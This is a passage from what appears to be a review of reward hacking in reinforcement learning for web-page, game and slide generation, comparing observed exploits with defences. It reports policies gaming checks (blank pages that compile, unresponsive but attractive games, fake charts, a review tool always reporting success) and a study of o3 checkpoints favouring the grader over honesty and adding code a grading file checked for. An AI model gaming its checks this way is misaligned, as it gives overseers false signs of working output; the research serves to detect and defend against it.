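The mixing was necessary because the original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Runs without it showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The corresponding faults in web pages are much more common. Weak policies write many dead buttons without any encouragement, and a screenshot doesn't reveal them, so exposure to this fault is probably high from the start. This is an inference from mathematics. The formula would also need adapting, because most web judges give grades rather than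 yes-or-no verdicts. *SimHack* (2026) describes another way to predict when detectable reward hacking will begin, and reports that its predictions carry over to runs with different model sizes and learning rates.

### Exploits by type of reward

Researchers have observed policies exploiting several kinds of frontend reward. For other kinds, an exploit can be predicted from how the reward works, but evidence from web pages is missing or indirect.

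| Reward | Matching exploit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linter | Code that builds but shows a blank screen | Observed, web pages |
| Screenshot grades | Attractive games that don't respond | Observed, web games |
| GUI agent's score | Plain pages with a few easily checked interactions | Observed, web games |
| Penalty for worse revisions | Requesting feedback less often | Observed, web pages |
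| Layout and style rules | Fake charts, cut-off text, distorted spacing | Observed, slides |
| Image-encoder similarity | Copies with similar features but wrong details | Inferred from charts and tables |
| Accessibility rules | Nearly empty pages | Inferred |
| Prepared browser tests | Expected labels and messages with nothing behind them | Inferred |
| Bonus for richer code | Event handlers that do nothing useful | Inferred |

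Yang, Xiao and colleagues reported the blank screens, and Li and colleagues reported the avoided feedback. A policy trained for *CogEvol* drew the charts in its slides with styled text because the rules for charts didn't cover styled text. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a policy that cut off overlong content and manipulated spacing in HTML slides. The model's developers responded by measuring the slides as the browser rendered them.

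A rising reward can hide such behaviour. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a slide-making agent that ended up repeatedly calling a review tool that always reported success. Its average reward had climbed from about −1 toward 0, and the researchers at first took the wide spread of rewards as a sign of healthy variety.

The inferred exploits may turn out to be minor. InterWebCoder's policy, for example, improved on benchmarks that don't use its training tests.

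### Games that worked better and looked worse

The clearest case on record comes from WebCatalyst. Wang and colleagues first trained their policy with the GUI Assessor as the only reward, then added a correction for appearance that they call the Visual Anchor:

| Reward | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Game functionality | Game appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.8% | 56.1 | 81.5 |
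| GUI Assessor | 52.2% | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| with Visual Anchor, starting model's pages as references | 55.5% | 57.3 | 82.7 |
| with Visual Anchor, GPT-5.5's pages as references | 56.8% | 58.2 | 82.3 |

With the GUI Assessor as the only training judge, the games worked better but scored ten points lower on appearance. The policy had simplified its layouts and left out features while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify, and the reward didn't discourage this. Different models graded the games in the final test, so the decline isn't just an artifact of the training judge.

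Wang and colleagues explain that a vision-language model may overlook worse visuals when functionality improves. The scoring formula may be another reason the policy could trade appearance for function. The session judge receives the step judge's scores and descriptions but no screenshots, and appearance makes up just 15 percent of its weighted average. A game that drops 10 points for appearance loses 1.5 points overall, while a gain of 8 points in interaction reliability, which has a weight of 20 percent, adds 1.6. The policy could therefore make this trade without lowering its score even if the judge noticed every ugly page.

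This judge's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, which is good by the usual standard. Accuracy on WebGen-Bench went up, so that benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

The Visual Anchor works as follows:

1. Before training, another model writes a reference page for each request, and the GUI Assessor operates it.
2. For both the reference and the policy's page, the system selects the screenshot that the step judge scored highest. This avoids comparing a finished game with a loading screen.
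3. A judge compares the two screenshots and returns a degradation score *D* from 0 to 100. *D* is 0 if the policy's page looks as good as the reference or better. The judge's instructions also tell it to ignore small or ambiguous differences.
4. The system subtracts *D* from the GUI Assessor's score *R*_GUI:

*r* = (*R*_GUI − *D*) / 100

Suppose one game scores 70 but looks noticeably worse than its reference, with *D* = 25, while another scores 64 and looks as good as its reference. Their rewards are 0.45 and 0.64, so the better-looking game now earns the higher reward. The penalty is one-sided, so a page gains nothing by looking better than the reference. It also doesn't have to resemble it.

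With references from GPT-5.5, appearance recovered to 82.3, slightly above its starting level. Functionality fell from 60.5 to 58.2, erasing about half of the GUI Assessor's gain on games, while accuracy on WebGen-Bench kept rising. This is a good trade if appearance matters, but the references didn't remove the tension between appearance and functionality.

References from the starting model worked nearly as well as GPT-5.5's at first, but several scores declined later in training, while GPT-5.5's references kept the gains more stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker references allow more visual decline. The method thus depends on a stronger model and protects less as the policy catches up. The finished WebCatalyst policy scored 87.5 for the appearance of its games, while GPT-5.5 scored 86.4. References from GPT-5.5 would now penalize few of the policy's pages, so its designs could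 decline to GPT-5.5's level without losing reward. Developers of the best available model would have no stronger model to supply references.

A good reference doesn't make up for a weak judge either. When the GUI Assessor used Qwen3.6-27B as its model, the trained policy scored 75.4 for appearance, six points lower than before training.

### Games that looked good and didn't work

*CogEvol* rewarded interactive teaching pages based only on their screenshots and content, without testing whether games responded to the player. It made games a third of the training batch to improve them, but its 4-billion-parameter model's game score fell by 12.1 points, while the other page types it had emphasized improved.

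They then had a script operate each page in a browser, made the result part of the reward, and gave zero to pages with severe failures. When they trained again from the same checkpoint on the same data, the game score rose by 5.8 points instead. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on the old reward had looked only mediocre on games, losing 9.7 points under the old judge. Under the new scoring, it lost 36 points and scored 18.8 on games, compared with 57.6 for the version trained on the new reward.

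The comparison on identical data is strong evidence that the reward caused the decline. The size of the recovery is less certain, because the same scoring system both trained and measured the new models. Human testers found 25 percent of 24 pages unusable before the fix and 10 percent of 30 pages afterwards, but with so few pages, chance could explain the difference.

A quality seems to be at risk when the policy can gain more reward by neglecting it. In WebCatalyst, the reward measured appearance but gave it too little weight. *CogEvol* concludes that "what the reward cannot measure, RL will quietly destroy", which is too general. Training with the old reward had still improved the 27B model's other types of page by 3.2 points on average under the new scoring, which includes interaction.

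### Models that consider their grader

None of these exploits requires the policy to know that a judge exists. But a model can also learn to think about what its grader rewards, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency.

Researchers studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others on documents stating the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the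 time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to put the grader's preferences ahead of those of users or developers also rose during training, though not equally in all of them.

This doesn't show that the WebCatalyst policy simplified its games to please a judge. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, from repeating actions that earned reward. They didn't test training on web pages, and the frontend policies are generally small research models.

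The finding matters more for developers who start from a stronger model. Such a model could find an exploit by reasoning that it would almost never produce by chance, so an estimate of exposure based on ordinary samples could be far too low. In the o3 run, for example, a checkpoint added unrelated code because a grading file in its working environment checked for it.

### What each defence blocks

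**Render gates** block pages that fail to display, but not pages that display and don't work. The gate in *CogEvol* also rejects pages with dead controls. The 27B model trained with it had no such failures on 500 test pages, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 19. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher overall, 67.2 to 63.7, so passing even this stricter gate is only weak evidence of quality.

**Freezing the verifier**, as WebGrader's developers did, keeps its standards constant but gives the policy the whole run to exploit the same mistakes. *CogEvol* went through five versions of its slide rules, each fixing something the policy had just learned to exploit. It corrected the verifier between runs and rescored the earlier models, which keeps results comparable, but an exploit can still spread until the run ends.

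**Hiding the tests** stops the policy from writing code for the exact checks, but the policy can still learn from its rewards what the tests accept. Hiding too much also makes the tests unfair, as when InterWebCoder's scripts looked for element IDs that the policy had to guess. For a coding agent, the tests have to be kept out of its files as well as its prompt. The verifier should also ignore the agent's account of its work, so Dou and colleagues have the verifier build and run the application itself.

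In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that if one model wrote both the solution to a task and the program that scores it, the program would tend to check how the solution was built instead of whether the task was done. They generate training tasks for agents that operate computers, a different field from writing web pages, and split the work between two models. One writes scripts that set up the starting state and a correctly completed state. The other writes the scoring program from the task and the two resulting states, without seeing the scripts. The scoring program must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to the completed one, and a scan rejects shortcuts such as awarding points just because a file exists.

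WebGrader follows a similar rule by planning its tests before looking at the page. InterWebCoder doesn't, since the model that writes its scripts reads the page's code. The evidence for the rule is indirect, mainly that training in *CUA-GYM* stayed stable. CUA-GYM's developers acknowledge that checks can still be too loose.

**Requiring evidence before a pass** is meant to keep judges from giving credit for things that aren't there. The best measurements of this problem come from medical question answering. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for meeting a requirement and deleted the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. In training runs with these judges, the reward rose while three stronger judges found that the answers met the requirements less well.

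Their remedy has the judge give three scores for each requirement: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The full method also revises the requirements and adds a separate reading test. Together, these changes raised accuracy on the medical benchmark PubMedQA by 6 to 20 points over ordinary training with a fixed judge, but that gain doesn't show how much the evidence rule contributed.

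A developer of a web verifier could run the same deletion test by disconnecting the cart on a page that passed and grading the page again. WebGrader's test with planted faults was similar. The remaining danger is that the page can display false evidence, such as a success message.

In a robotics experiment, *CriticHack* (2026) found that a visual reward model gave failures involving the wrong object an average score of 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 it gave real successes. When the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place and rendered the scene again, the failures scored 0.19 and the successes 0.61. A web verifier could similarly hide the "Added!" message and show the judge only the contents of the cart.

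**References** set a minimum standard, but only for the qualities that the verifier compares. The Visual Anchor compares only the best screenshot of each page, so a game with a polished main screen and an ugly second level could avoid the penalty.

**A second grader** is most useful outside the reward, where the policy isn't training against it. The decline in WebCatalyst's games was visible only because a separate benchmark graded their appearance. In *ViCo* (2026), which trains models to reproduce charts as code, the training reward and an independent GPT-4o judge's score rose together for most of a 2,000-step run, and the judge's score slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5 near the end. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, at least when the task has a reference and the reward checks its structure. But two vision-language models can miss the same flaws, so a second grader should preferably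 use a different kind of evidence from the first. For this reason, Wang, Lu and colleagues compare the scoring program's result with a visual judge's, and send a task back for correction if the two disagree too much.

**Human spot checks** can reveal faults that no one thought to measure, but small samples often miss rare ones. If an exploit affects 1 percent of pages, a random sample of 30 has a 74 percent chance of missing it. If it affects 10 percent, that chance falls to about 4 percent. In the shop example, a check before training would probably find nothing, but the same check after 50 updates would very likely catch the exploit before it reached most pages. Testers can improve their chances by looking first at the pages with the highest rewards and trying the buttons themselves.
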